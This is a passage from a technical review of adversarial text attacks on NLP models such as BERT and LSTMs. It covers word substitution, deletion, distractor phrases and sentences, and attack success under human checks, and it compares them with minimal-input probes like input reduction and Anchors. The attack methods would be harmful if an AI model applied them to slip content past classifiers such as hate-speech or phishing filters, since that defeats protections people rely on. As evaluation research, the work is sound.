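Small changes in wording more easily change the correct label in entailment tasks. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a test set from attacks on five tasks, including entailment and SST-2, the set of sentences from film reviews. They discarded texts that failed to fool all three of their models, as well as word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five trained annotators then labelled each remaining text, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed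 on the original label. After this filtering, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0% on SST-2 and from 61.5% to 1.6% on MNLI, an entailment dataset.

Of the attacks' texts that reached annotators, about 53% failed their check on SST-2 and 71% on MNLI. Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of the texts change the meaning or mislead people, but their own breakdown doesn't support that. On SST-2, automatic filters removed about 78% of the word-level texts before any annotator saw them, and a text removed for fooling only one model may neither change the meaning nor mislead people.

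Some unaltered texts would also fail a test that requires at least four of five annotators to label them correctly. Annotators labelled 89% of ordinary SST-2 texts and 80% of ordinary MNLI texts correctly. If their mistakes were independent, about 9% and 25% of unaltered texts would fail. The altered texts failed far more often.

For TextFooler on SST-2, the annotators rejected 63% of the texts they saw, which seems inconsistent with the 85.9% that readers labelled correctly in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. One reason is that four out of five people had to agree. Another is probably that a text had to fool all three models. If an attack actually turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, every good model will change its answer, so this filter favours texts whose correct label has changed.

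### How much success survives stricter rules?

Attackers can also set stricter limits on changes during the search. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98 and added a grammar checker. They based both similarity thresholds on human ratings. The texts that passed scored about 4 out of 5 for keeping their meaning, and workers found it harder to tell altered reviews from originals, guessing right 58.8% of the time instead of 69.2%. But with these limits, the attack rarely succeeded against BERT.

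| Rules | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's usual rules | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Stricter rules | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Stricter rules, no word-similarity limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

Most of the drop comes from the word-similarity limit. The grammar checker lowered success by less than two points on every dataset.

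In the same experiments, Morris and colleagues gave the searches from TextFooler and the genetic attack identical rules on MR, and the genetic search did slightly better. Its success rate was 95.0% against 91.1% under the usual rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the stricter ones. TextFooler's higher published success rates came from looser rules, though its search does need far fewer queries.

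TextFooler checks each new version of a text against the previous version instead of the original. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original at the same thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. When they required a word similarity of at least 0.8 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9, it fell to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

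Strict thresholds also throw away fair examples. Suppose that in the four-word review "splendid" has a similarity of 0.75 to "brilliant", and that under a limit of 0.9 the only permitted replacements are "superb", "stirring" and "comical". Using all three gives a total of

2.5 + 1 + 1.8 − 1 − 2 = 2.3,

so the label stays "positive" and the attack fails. The model's weakness is still there, because "splendid touching funny slow" would fool it, but the rules no longer let the attack find it. Hauser and colleagues make the same objection to the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98, which exclude many replacements that their workers accepted. The low success rates under strict rules are therefore closer to a minimum than to a full count of BERT's errors.

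### Human checks since 2025

It is still unclear whether newer attacks preserve meaning, partly because their developers often rely on automatic measures. *destroR* (2025), a set of attacks on Bangla classifiers, uses a sentence encoder to keep altered texts similar to the originals, but the encoder can overestimate similarity for very short texts. It leaves a human study to future work. *Q-FAKER* (2025) reports that its altered texts keep their meaning and read naturally, but it had only four human evaluators.

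*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review research papers. The papers altered by TextFooler and BERT-Attack had similarity scores above 0.98 when compared with the originals, which the study presents as evidence that the changes preserved the meaning. This is weak evidence, because most of each paper was unchanged and would raise the score whatever the new words meant.

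Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge hard-label attacks on BERT. It labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly. The attacks scored between 60.6% and 66.2% on their measure of whether the altered reviews kept the original meaning, with their own attack, LBA, slightly ahead. GPT-4o is not an independent judge, because LBA can fool it too. When it mislabels an altered review, the meaning may have changed, or GPT-4o may have made the same kind of mistake as BERT.

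The attack by Fazla and colleagues kept the meaning of only 7% of the texts in a manual check and scored lowest in its competition. They suspect that many of the meanings changed because of the masked language model, which may produce an antonym.

Reading comprehension needs a different check, because an altered paragraph may no longer contain the answer, and a similarity score can't test for that directly. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) has two people look for the answer in the altered paragraph, lets them leave it blank, and brings in a third if they disagree.

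### Was BERT really fragile?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest. They argue in part that attacks tend to insert words the model has rarely seen. On AG News, the typical word that TextFooler removed had appeared 736 times in the training data, while the typical replacement had appeared 18 times. This explains many of the errors, but the model should still handle a rare word correctly when it is a true synonym that a reader would understand.

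Some altered texts clearly keep their meaning and still cause errors. In one example from Morris and colleagues, a reviewer advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and BERT changes its answer when "film" becomes "films". A large version of BERT correctly labelled only 42% of the TextFooler texts that passed the human filter of Wang and colleagues, averaged over the five tasks, and the best model they tested managed 67%. Wang and colleagues kept only texts that had already fooled versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so these scores show that real errors exist but not how common they are.

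Defenders of the attacks can also point out that an attacker may not care about style. In an example from Morris and colleagues, people who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't mind as long as they can follow it. The conditions on grammar and oddness can reasonably be dropped in some settings like this, but they still matter for a phishing e-mail that has to look genuine, as Dyrmishi and colleagues note. The attack must also preserve the meaning in either case. If it edits a hateful comment until it is no longer hateful, the filter is right to let it through.

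Another defence is that choosing words to fit the context produces better texts. Readers suspected BAE's and CLARE's texts less often than TextFooler's, but labelled them correctly only 55.4% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Hauser and colleagues found that requiring even a modest word similarity of 0.5 cut BERT-Attack's success on AG News from 79.4% to 20.7%, and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%. Most of these two attacks' successes therefore depended on words that fit the sentence but were not close synonyms of the words they replaced.

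## What do models do when only a few words are left?

If a minimal-input probe removes so many words that readers can no longer answer, but the model still gives its original answer, that answer is based on something readers would not accept as evidence.

### Input reduction

Input reduction, the probe by Feng and colleagues, repeats a short loop:

1. Score every remaining word by how far the probability of the original answer falls without it.
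2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shortened text. If the answer is still the original one, go back to step 1. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

The loop recalculates the scores in every round, and it never needs to know the correct answer.

The four-word review starts with a total of 4. "Slow" has the lowest score, −1, so it is removed first and the total rises to 5. "Moving" and "funny" tie at 2. Removing "moving" lowers the total to 3, and then removing "funny" lowers it to 1. Only "brilliant" remains, and the model still classifies the review as "positive" with a probability of 0.73. The reduction stops there because an empty review would have a total of −2. The result is sensible, since a reader who saw only "brilliant" would also guess that the review was favourable.

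The results are much stranger in reading comprehension. One example paragraph explains that John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and that Tesla spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs instead. The model marks the right answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cuts the question to the single word "did", the model marks the same answer and its confidence rises to 0.91.

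Feng and colleagues ran the probe on the datasets SQuAD (reading comprehension), SNLI (entailment) and VQA (visual question answering). They shortened only one of the two parts of each input, so the model always had the whole paragraph, premise or picture. The three models were built around LSTMs and predate BERT.

Always removing the lowest-scoring word is greedy and can miss a shorter result. Feng and colleagues therefore used a beam search that can remove any of the few lowest-scoring words at each step. For a text of L words, the number of options is max(1, min(5, L − 3)), so the search has five options when the text has eight or more words and one when it has four or fewer.

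| Dataset | Shortened part | Mean length after reduction | Example of a remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Question | 2.27 words | "did" |
| SNLI | Hypothesis | 1.50 words | "dancing" |
| VQA | Question | 2.30 words | "flower?" |

The models were about as confident on the shortened inputs as on the full ones, slightly less so on SQuAD and SNLI and slightly more so on VQA. In the SNLI example about the dancers in the street, the model was 98% confident that the full hypothesis contradicted the premise. When the hypothesis was shortened to "dancing", which if anything agrees with the premise, the model still answered "contradiction" with 71% confidence.

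The problem is easy to see with paired inputs, because one or two words are obviously too few for a question. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis and quiz questions, two tasks in which the model receives a single text.

### Can people still answer?

To check that the reduced texts were uninformative, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the original versions and another answered the reduced ones. In a further test, workers saw an original text with two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words removed at random, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

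| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred input reduction to random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. The model would score 100% on the same reduced texts, because Feng and colleagues chose examples it got right and the reduction doesn't change its answer.

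People lost most of their ability to answer on SQuAD and much of it on VQA. The workers' preferences were mostly split almost evenly, so the words that the model needed looked almost random to them. The exception was VQA, where a clear majority preferred input reduction.

The SNLI results are less dramatic than the one-word hypotheses suggest. Guessing without reading the text would average 33% over the three labels, even if the guesser favored one label. The workers averaged 47% on the reduced hypotheses, compared with 69% on the originals. Some single words carry information. If the premise describes people dancing, for example, the word "sleeping" is decent evidence of a contradiction. Feng and colleagues call most of the reduced texts "nonsensical", which fits the SQuAD questions better than the SNLI hypotheses.

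### Overconfidence and shifting scores

Feng and colleagues give two explanations, the first of which is overconfidence. Training rewards a model for putting nearly all of its probability on the right label, and every training text in these datasets has a right label, so the model isn't trained to be unsure when a text supports no answer. Image researchers had already found this problem with "rubbish examples", pictures that a person would not assign to any class but that a network classifies with high confidence.

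One of their SQuAD examples shows the process word by word. In the paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model assigns separate confidences to the start and end of the answer.

| Question | Confidence (beginning, end) |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
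| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

"Broncos" is removed first because the model gives it the lowest importance. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model keeps answering "Stanford University". Its confidence drops only when "where" is removed. The model may have picked a place mentioned near the word "practiced", which would explain why it needed "where" and "practice" but not the team's name.

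Feng and colleagues tested whether overtraining was the cause, since overtrained networks tend to be overconfident. They ran input reduction on copies of the SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data. The early copies gave similar results, so stopping sooner would not have helped. They had more success training models to make low-confidence predictions on reduced texts.

The other explanation is that the importance scores change after each removal. For the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", the probe first removes "contest", after which "advertisement" is the most important word. It then removes "QuickBooks", which makes "advertisement" the least important word, so the probe removes that next. The model's answer stays the same throughout. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that removing a word barely changes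 the output but greatly changes how the output depends on the remaining words. A ranking made on the full question can therefore look reasonable even though the reduction ends in nonsense.

A shift in the scores doesn't always indicate a fault. When either "moving" or "funny" is enough for a "positive" label, both score zero until the probe removes one of them. The label then depends on the other word, so that word's score should rise. Overconfidence is the more basic problem in the SQuAD examples, because "Broncos" would have scored high from the start if removing it had made the model unsure.

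Neither explanation accounts for why a particular leftover word goes with a particular answer. Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each class to a second model with a different design, and it gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. The two models probably agreed so often because they had learned some of the same associations from the data. SNLI is known to contain such associations, and a model can learn to predict many of its labels from the hypothesis alone. Feng and colleagues mention this but mainly blame poor estimates of uncertainty. Both causes probably contribute, with the data linking a word to a label and training leaving the model too sure of the link.

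### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, developed a similar probe for a different purpose. They wanted to explain a model's decisions by finding every separate group of words that would justify them.

The user first chooses a confidence threshold, τ. A set of words S is sufficient if

f(x_S) ≥ τ,

where x_S is the text with every word outside S masked, and f is the model's confidence in its original answer. Carter and colleagues mask a word by replacing its vector with the average of all word vectors. The search has three steps:

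1. Mask the words one at a time, always choosing the word whose loss leaves the confidence highest, until the whole text is masked.
2. Put the words back in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored words are a sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset for good and repeat the search on the remaining words. Stop when they can no longer reach τ together.

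For the four-word review, suppose that τ is 0.7 and that a masked word adds nothing to the total. The method masks "slow", "moving", "funny" and "brilliant", in that order. It then restores "brilliant", which gives a probability of 0.73, so the first subset is {brilliant}. The remaining words, "moving funny slow", also have a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73, so the search continues. The method masks "slow", "moving" and "funny", then restores "funny", which gives a total of 0 and a probability of 0.5. This is below τ, so it also restores "moving", which raises the probability to 0.88. The second subset is {moving, funny}. The only word left, "slow", gives a probability of 0.05, so the method stops.

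Input reduction found only "brilliant". The second subset shows that the model would have classified the review as positive even without its strongest word.

The result depends on the threshold τ. If τ is 0.9, "brilliant" alone is no longer enough, so the method returns {brilliant, funny}, with a probability of 0.95. The remaining words, "moving" and "slow", total −1, so there is no second subset. The subset {brilliant, moving} would have been just as good, but the method misses it because "brilliant" is already used. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) points out this limitation with the review "Tastes good, refreshing". "Tastes" with either adjective justifies the taste rating, but the method can use "Tastes" only once.

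No word can be dropped from a subset that the method returns without taking the confidence below τ. The first step always masks the word that matters least, so if losing even that word takes the confidence below τ, losing any other word in the subset would too. The subset may not be the smallest possible, because a different order of masking might have led to a shorter one.

Masking the entire text before putting anything back is useful because a model's confidence can fall and then recover as more is masked. When Carter and colleagues masked an image of a 9, the confidence of a handwritten-digit classifier fell below 0.7 while many pixels were still visible, then rose above 0.7 again with far fewer. Input reduction stops at the first change of answer, so it would miss a shorter text at which confidence recovers.

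The search masks p words one at a time, which takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 runs of the model. That is 10 runs for the four-word review and about 23,000 for an average IMDB review. Finding k subsets takes on the order of p²k runs, or pk rounds if the computer tests all the candidates in a round at once.

Finding the smallest subset with certainty is harder still. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, even when the masked positions have fixed values. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case. They also proved that guaranteeing a subset even roughly close to the smallest is NP-hard.

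Some answers have no sufficient input subset. The classifier for the four-word review labels an empty review "negative" with a probability of 0.88, so a negative label requires no words. Carter and colleagues' method returns nothing in such cases, and input reduction would remove every word.

### What the beer reviews showed

Carter and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews, using an LSTM that predicted the reviewer's aroma rating on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked for the words that kept a favourable prediction at 0.85 or higher. The median subset contained 3.9% of the review, and most reviews had only one or two subsets. When they built sufficient subsets from LIME's word ranking instead, the median was 7.2%.

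These subsets are much easier to understand than "did". They include "smell amazing wonderful", "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "creme brulee brulee". A few words of praise can show that a review is favourable, but one or two words can rarely identify a question.

The model still didn't rely on the same text as people do. Human annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in some of the reviews, and when Carter and colleagues gave the LSTM only those sentences, the predicted rating often didn't stay high. In one review it fell from 0.93 to 0.62, so the model had relied partly on sentences about something else.

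The subsets also differed between two models with nearly the same accuracy. For a CNN trained on the same reviews, general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice" was often enough, though it could just as well describe the taste. The LSTM more often relied on combinations such as "complex aroma". Subsets from one model were usually insufficient for the other.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 81.3% agreement on reduced SNLI inputs, because the two tests used different standards. The second SNLI model only had to choose the same label out of three, with any level of confidence, while the second beer model had to predict a rating of at least 0.85.

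### When the other words change

Whether a subset of words is sufficient depends on what replaces the other words. "Brilliant" alone has a total of 1, so it is sufficient when the other three words are missing. But adding back "slow" from the original review lowers the total to 0, which changes the classifier's answer to "negative".

Anchors, a method by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, deals with this by testing many different stand-ins. It keeps a chosen set of words, the anchor, and varies the rest of the text at random. As *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) defines it, the anchor's precision is the probability that the model gives its original answer to such a variant:

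precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z contains A).

Here x is the original text and z is a random variant. The anchor's coverage is the share of all random variants that contain its words. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the method returns the anchor with the highest coverage among those that very probably meet a required precision. Trying every combination of words is infeasible, so the method starts with single words and adds a word to each of the best few candidates at each step, much like a beam search (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021).

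Suppose each word of the four-word review outside the anchor has an even chance of being deleted. If the anchor is "brilliant", there are eight equally likely variants, and only "brilliant slow" changes the answer, so the precision is 7/8, or 0.875. This anchor is enough if the required precision is 0.8, and it covers half of all variants. Reaching 0.95 takes a second favourable word, which raises the precision to 1 but lowers the coverage to a quarter.

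In a restaurant review example from *A Sea of Words* (2022), a four-word anchor has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The paper also proves that Anchors can leave out a word that matters if the word occurs too often in the text. This is probably because random changes almost always leave at least one copy in place, so the model's answer stays the same even if the anchor omits the word.

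High precision still allows exceptions, and an attacker would look for exactly those. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, therefore looked for sets of words with a mathematical guarantee. A set E qualifies if

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E(t).

M is the model, and x is the text t written as word vectors. B_E(t) contains every version of t in which the words in E stay fixed and each other word's vector lies within a limited region, usually the smallest box around the vectors of its nearest neighbours. The method finds one of the smallest sets E that qualify.

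One of their two algorithms repeatedly guesses a set of words and checks whether it is sufficient. A verification program either proves that it is or returns a counterexample, a version of the text that keeps those words but changes the model's answer. A sufficient set must include at least one of the words that the counterexample changed, so the algorithm next tries the smallest set that meets this condition for every counterexample so far.

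It's easy to follow this on the four-word review if the only permitted changes are the synonyms from the substitution attacks. With no words fixed, "splendid touching funny slow" is a counterexample, since its total is 0. A valid set must therefore contain "brilliant" or "moving". The algorithm tries {brilliant}. The worst version that keeps this word is "brilliant touching comical sluggish", with a total of

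3 + 0.5 + 1.8 − 1.5 − 2 = 1.8,

so {brilliant} is guaranteed to be sufficient. {moving} would have passed too, because its worst version has a total of 0.8. Yet "moving" by itself has a total of 0 and gets the label "negative". It is sufficient when synonyms replace the other words but not when the other words are missing.

La Malfa and colleagues tested their method on 40 film reviews and Twitter posts, and compared it with Anchors on two of their three datasets. The anchors had an average precision between 0.971 and 0.996, but at most 12.5% had a guarantee, and for one CNN none did. This is a strict test for Anchors, which wasn't designed to give guarantees. The boxes also contain vectors that don't belong to any word, so some of the counterexamples may not be possible texts. But the gap is so wide that precision is clearly a poor measure of safety against an attacker.

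The method behind this guarantee worked on small networks and texts of up to 100 words. The permitted changes to the other words must be modest, because if they are too large, the only guaranteed set is the whole text. This happened with a ten-word review that praised a film as a "gorgeously elaborate continuation" of The Lord of the Rings.

Searching for guaranteed sets can also reveal bias. La Malfa and colleagues searched for sets without proper names, and for some film reviews no such set existed. For those reviews, the classifier's answer depended on a name, such as an actor's or a character's, which should not decide whether a review is favourable.

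### Results with BERT

The SQuAD and beer-review results come from older networks. Bassan and colleagues ran the subset method and Anchors on BERT. They then checked how often BERT kept its original answer when they replaced the unselected words with mask tokens or random words. They also trained versions of BERT, one for each kind of replacement, to output a sufficient set with each answer.

| Method and dataset | Text kept | Same answer with mask tokens | Same answer with random words |
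|---|---|---|---|
| Subset method, IMDB | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| Anchors, IMDB | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% |
| Trained for mask tokens, IMDB | 29.0% | 98.1% | – |
| Trained for random words, IMDB | 49.7% | – | 95.7% |
| Subset method, SNLI | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| Anchors, SNLI | 10.0% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| Trained for mask tokens, SNLI | 39.0% | 95.9% | – |
| Trained for random words, SNLI | 53.7% | – | 95.4% |

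On IMDB, Anchors looks as reliable as the subset method when the missing words are replaced with random words, but far less reliable when they are replaced with mask tokens. On SNLI, both methods fail more than half the time. The subset method guarantees its result only for the type of replacement used during the search, so its low figure of 49.3% may mean that the check used a different type. The versions of BERT that Bassan and colleagues trained do much better on SNLI, but they keep about 40% to 50% of the text, so a sufficient set for BERT on this task may not be very small.

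For BERT, the subset method kept over a fifth of an IMDB review, compared with 3.9% of a beer review for the older LSTM. This suggests that reducing a text to one word is not typical of every model and task. It doesn't prove that BERT uses more of a text, because the datasets, thresholds and replacements for removed words all differ.

### Explanation or fault?

Carter and colleagues treat the few words left as an explanation of the model's decision, while Feng and colleagues treat them as a sign that something is wrong with the model. Both can be right if the model relies on patterns that look like nonsense to people, because an accurate explanation would then look like nonsense too.

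The best-known evidence for such patterns comes from a study of images, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used the same backward search to reduce small photographs of animals and vehicles to 5% of their pixels. Four people identified 19.2% of the reduced photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%. A network trained on complete photographs identified 94.8%, almost matching its accuracy on complete ones. New networks trained only on the reduced photographs reached 95.0% on reduced versions of new photographs, but only 51.3% when the pixels were chosen at random. The researchers conclude that the remaining pixels contain real statistical patterns and that the network's confidence in them is not just a calibration error.

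This evidence has a weakness, because the network that chose which pixels to keep had already classified the complete photograph. A new network trained on the remainders may therefore get the label from that choice. Other networks trained on complete photographs classified only 26% to 29% of one network's remainders correctly. The objection applies less to the agreement between the two SNLI models, because Feng and colleagues did not train the second model on reduced texts. That agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that some of the patterns in text come from the data.

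A more serious problem for the first reading is that words can be sufficient without being the words the model used in the full text. Camburu and colleagues construct a simple example. A model rates the taste of a beer after assigning each opinion word to the nearest aspect word, such as "Tastes" or "smell". In the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the taste rating comes from the first "amazing", because the second is assigned to "smell". If a probe removes both the first "amazing" and "smell", the second "amazing" is assigned to "Tastes" instead, and the taste rating stays the same. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" are therefore a sufficient set, although the second "amazing" did not contribute to the original rating.

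The SQuAD model may mark "Colorado Springs experiments" in that paragraph whatever the question is, just as the classifier for the four-word review labels an empty text "negative". If so, the word "did" remains after the deletions but doesn't cause the answer. Running the model with an empty question would settle this.

A short remainder also leaves out evidence against the answer. "Slow" never appears in a sufficient subset of the four-word review, so a reader of the explanation would not learn that the review contains a complaint. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes the related point that important words can be left out of a sufficient set. For instance, removing "brilliant" from the review doesn't change its label.

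Whether a short remainder indicates a fault depends on whether a reader could answer from it. "Brilliant" is reasonable evidence for a favourable review, so a model that answers "positive" has made no mistake. A question about the Super Bowl that names no team has no definite answer in the paragraph, so a confidence of 0.92 is wrong however the model arrived at it. That confidence doesn't prove that the model ignored "Broncos" in the full question. A direct test would replace "Broncos" with "Panthers", which changes the right answer to the San Jose State facility. If the model still answered "Stanford University", it would be making the same mistake on a question that people can answer.

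## How exactly do the attacks differ from minimal-input probes?

Using the same importance scores, a deletion attack cuts the four-word review to "funny slow", while input reduction cuts it to "brilliant". The table compares the methods in more detail, with input reduction representing the other probes.

| | Deletion attack | Substitution attack | Input reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Change the model's answer | Change the model's answer | Keep the model's answer |
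| Words altered first | Most important | Most important | Least important |
| Limits on edits | As few deletions as possible, sometimes only of inessential words | Near-synonyms that fit the sentence | None on meaning, and any number of words can go |
| The model is at fault if | A reader would still give the original answer | A reader would still give the original answer | A reader could no longer give the original answer |
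| What a person sees | Most of the text, without some key words | A full-length text with some odd word choices | A few words, often meaningless |

The row on fault is the easiest to get wrong. An attack reveals a fault in the model only if a reader judges that the altered text still supports the original answer, whereas a probe reveals one only if a reader judges that the shortened text no longer does. Neither method can make that judgment itself, because both work only from the model's output.

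### The same program with a different goal

The code of TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks, shows how closely the methods are related. It implements both TextFooler and input reduction as "recipes" with the same four components: a goal function that scores altered texts, a transformation that makes the edits, constraints that rule some edits out, and a search method for choosing which edits to try.

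| Part | TextFooler | Input reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Lower the correct label's probability until the label changes | Remove as many words as possible while the label stays the same |
| Transformation | Swap a word for one of its 50 nearest neighbours | Delete a word |
| Constraints | Leave stop words alone, change no word twice, and pass checks on word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity | Leave stop words alone and change no word twice |
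| Search method | Greedy, with words ranked by deletion | Greedy, with words ranked by deletion |

The last row is the same line of code in both recipes. As TextAttack implements it, the search deletes each word in turn, scores the shortened texts with the goal function, and puts the word with the highest score first. For an attack, the score rises as the probability of the correct label falls. For input reduction, the score is

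(words removed + P(correct label)) / (words in the original text),

or 0 if the label has changed. Every text in the ranking step has lost exactly one word, so the probability decides the order. These are the scores for the four-word review, taking the attack's score as one minus the probability:

| Word deleted | Score as an attack | Score as input reduction |
|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.27 | 0.43 |
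| moving | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| funny | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| slow | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The attack therefore deletes "brilliant" first, while input reduction deletes "slow" first. Replacing only the goal function in the input-reduction recipe with the attack's goal function produces the greedy deletion attack, which deletes "brilliant" and "moving" and then stops.

The library's version of input reduction differs a little from Feng and colleagues' procedure. It ranks the words only once, skips texts that the model gets wrong, and never deletes stop words. For example, it could not reduce the question about Astor's money to "did", because it would have to keep "what" and "on".

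Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, but according to a comment in TextAttack's TextFooler recipe, their released program used 0.5. A later study that reports a minimum of 0.5 has therefore not necessarily loosened the original attack's constraint.

AllenNLP, another open-source library, registers input reduction as an "Attacker", although its documentation says that the method leaves the prediction unchanged. This makes sense for programmers because they can reuse the same code, but "success" then refers to two opposite kinds of error.

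### Four possible outcomes

An edit can change the right answer, the model's answer, both, or neither. The model is clearly wrong in the two cases where only one of the two answers changes. For an example of each, suppose that "never" has a weight of −0.5 in the classifier for the four-word review.

| Altered review | Right answer | Model's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb stirring comical slow | Still "positive" | Still "positive" | Correct |
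| splendid touching funny slow | Still "positive" | Changes to "negative" | Oversensitivity |
| slow | Changes to "negative" | Changes to "negative" | Correct |
| never brilliant never moving never funny slow | Changes to "negative" | Still "positive" | Overstability |

A model is oversensitive when its answer changes although the right answer has not. It is overstable, which some researchers call undersensitive, when its answer stays the same although the right answer has changed or can no longer be known. In the last example, the three uses of "never" lower the total only from 4 to 2.5, because a model that just adds up weights can't apply a negation to the next word.

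Attacks test for oversensitivity and minimal-input probes test for overstability, but the reported results of both can include correct answers. Even when an edit changes the right answer, a model that changes its answer can still be wrong if there are more than two labels.

Some datasets test both weaknesses. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, has one subset for oversensitivity and another for overstability. Its baseline models gave a different answer to about 16% to 22% of the paraphrased questions, and did so more often when the paraphrase shared fewer words with the original question.

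Overstability is harder to establish when an edit leaves no right answer. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), Welbl, Minervini and colleagues object that reduced texts are usually unnatural, so it is unclear what a model should do with them. A model trained on the original SQuAD had to mark some part of the paragraph even when the question was just "did". Its high confidence was a fault, but any answer would have been arbitrary. Other researchers have therefore looked for overstability in questions closer to normal ones.

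### Changing the subject of a question

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied a visual question answering model that was right 61.1% of the time. To find the words it relied on, they used integrated gradients. This method starts from an empty question, brings in the word vectors gradually, and adds up each word's effect along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

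F is the probability of the model's answer, x is the full question, x′ is the empty one, and α runs from 0 to 1. For the four-word review, the method gives "brilliant" a score of 0.43, "moving" and "funny" 0.29 each, and "slow" −0.14. These scores add up to 0.86, which is the probability of "positive" for the full review (0.98) minus its probability for an empty one (0.12). The scores have the same 3 : 2 : 2 : −1 ratio as the weights, unlike deletion scores based on the probability.

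In the picture questions, generic words such as "what" and "how" often mattered most, while many nouns mattered very little. The model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. It gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast they were speaking.

Mudrakarta and colleagues then replaced the subjects of questions with ten nouns that consistently had little influence, such as "childhood", "copyrights" and "tweet". On average, the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. This is strong evidence that it made little use of the subject, but not all of the unchanged answers are errors. Some of the new questions make no sense, and the answer to a yes-or-no question could stay the same by chance even if the model fully accounted for the new noun.

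They also deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, which left most questions empty. The model still kept more than half of its original accuracy, but it kept 44.3% even when every question was completely empty. Most of the remaining accuracy therefore came from the picture and from answers that are common in the dataset, rather than from the word "color".

The same model that can ignore a word that should change its answer was also oversensitive to irrelevant words. Adding "in not a lot of words" to the start of each question lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%, although the phrase doesn't change the answer. When the attacker could choose among three such phrases for each question, accuracy fell to 19%. Three phrases made of words with little influence, such as "tell me", lowered accuracy only to 46.9%.

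A model that answers questions about tables had similar problems. It kept over half of its accuracy with only five vocabulary items and information about which columns matched the question. But when Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted words with no content, such as "a", "at" and "the", accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, a loss of about one in seven correct answers. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered one of the operations the model used to find the answer. Because these deletions don't change the right answer, the drop in accuracy shows oversensitivity. TextAttack's recipes for TextFooler and input reduction would miss this weakness because they don't change stop words.

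### Adding a sentence that looks like an answer

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked the paragraph instead of the question. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the model correctly answered John Elway. When they added a sentence to the paragraph saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the model answered Jeff Dean.

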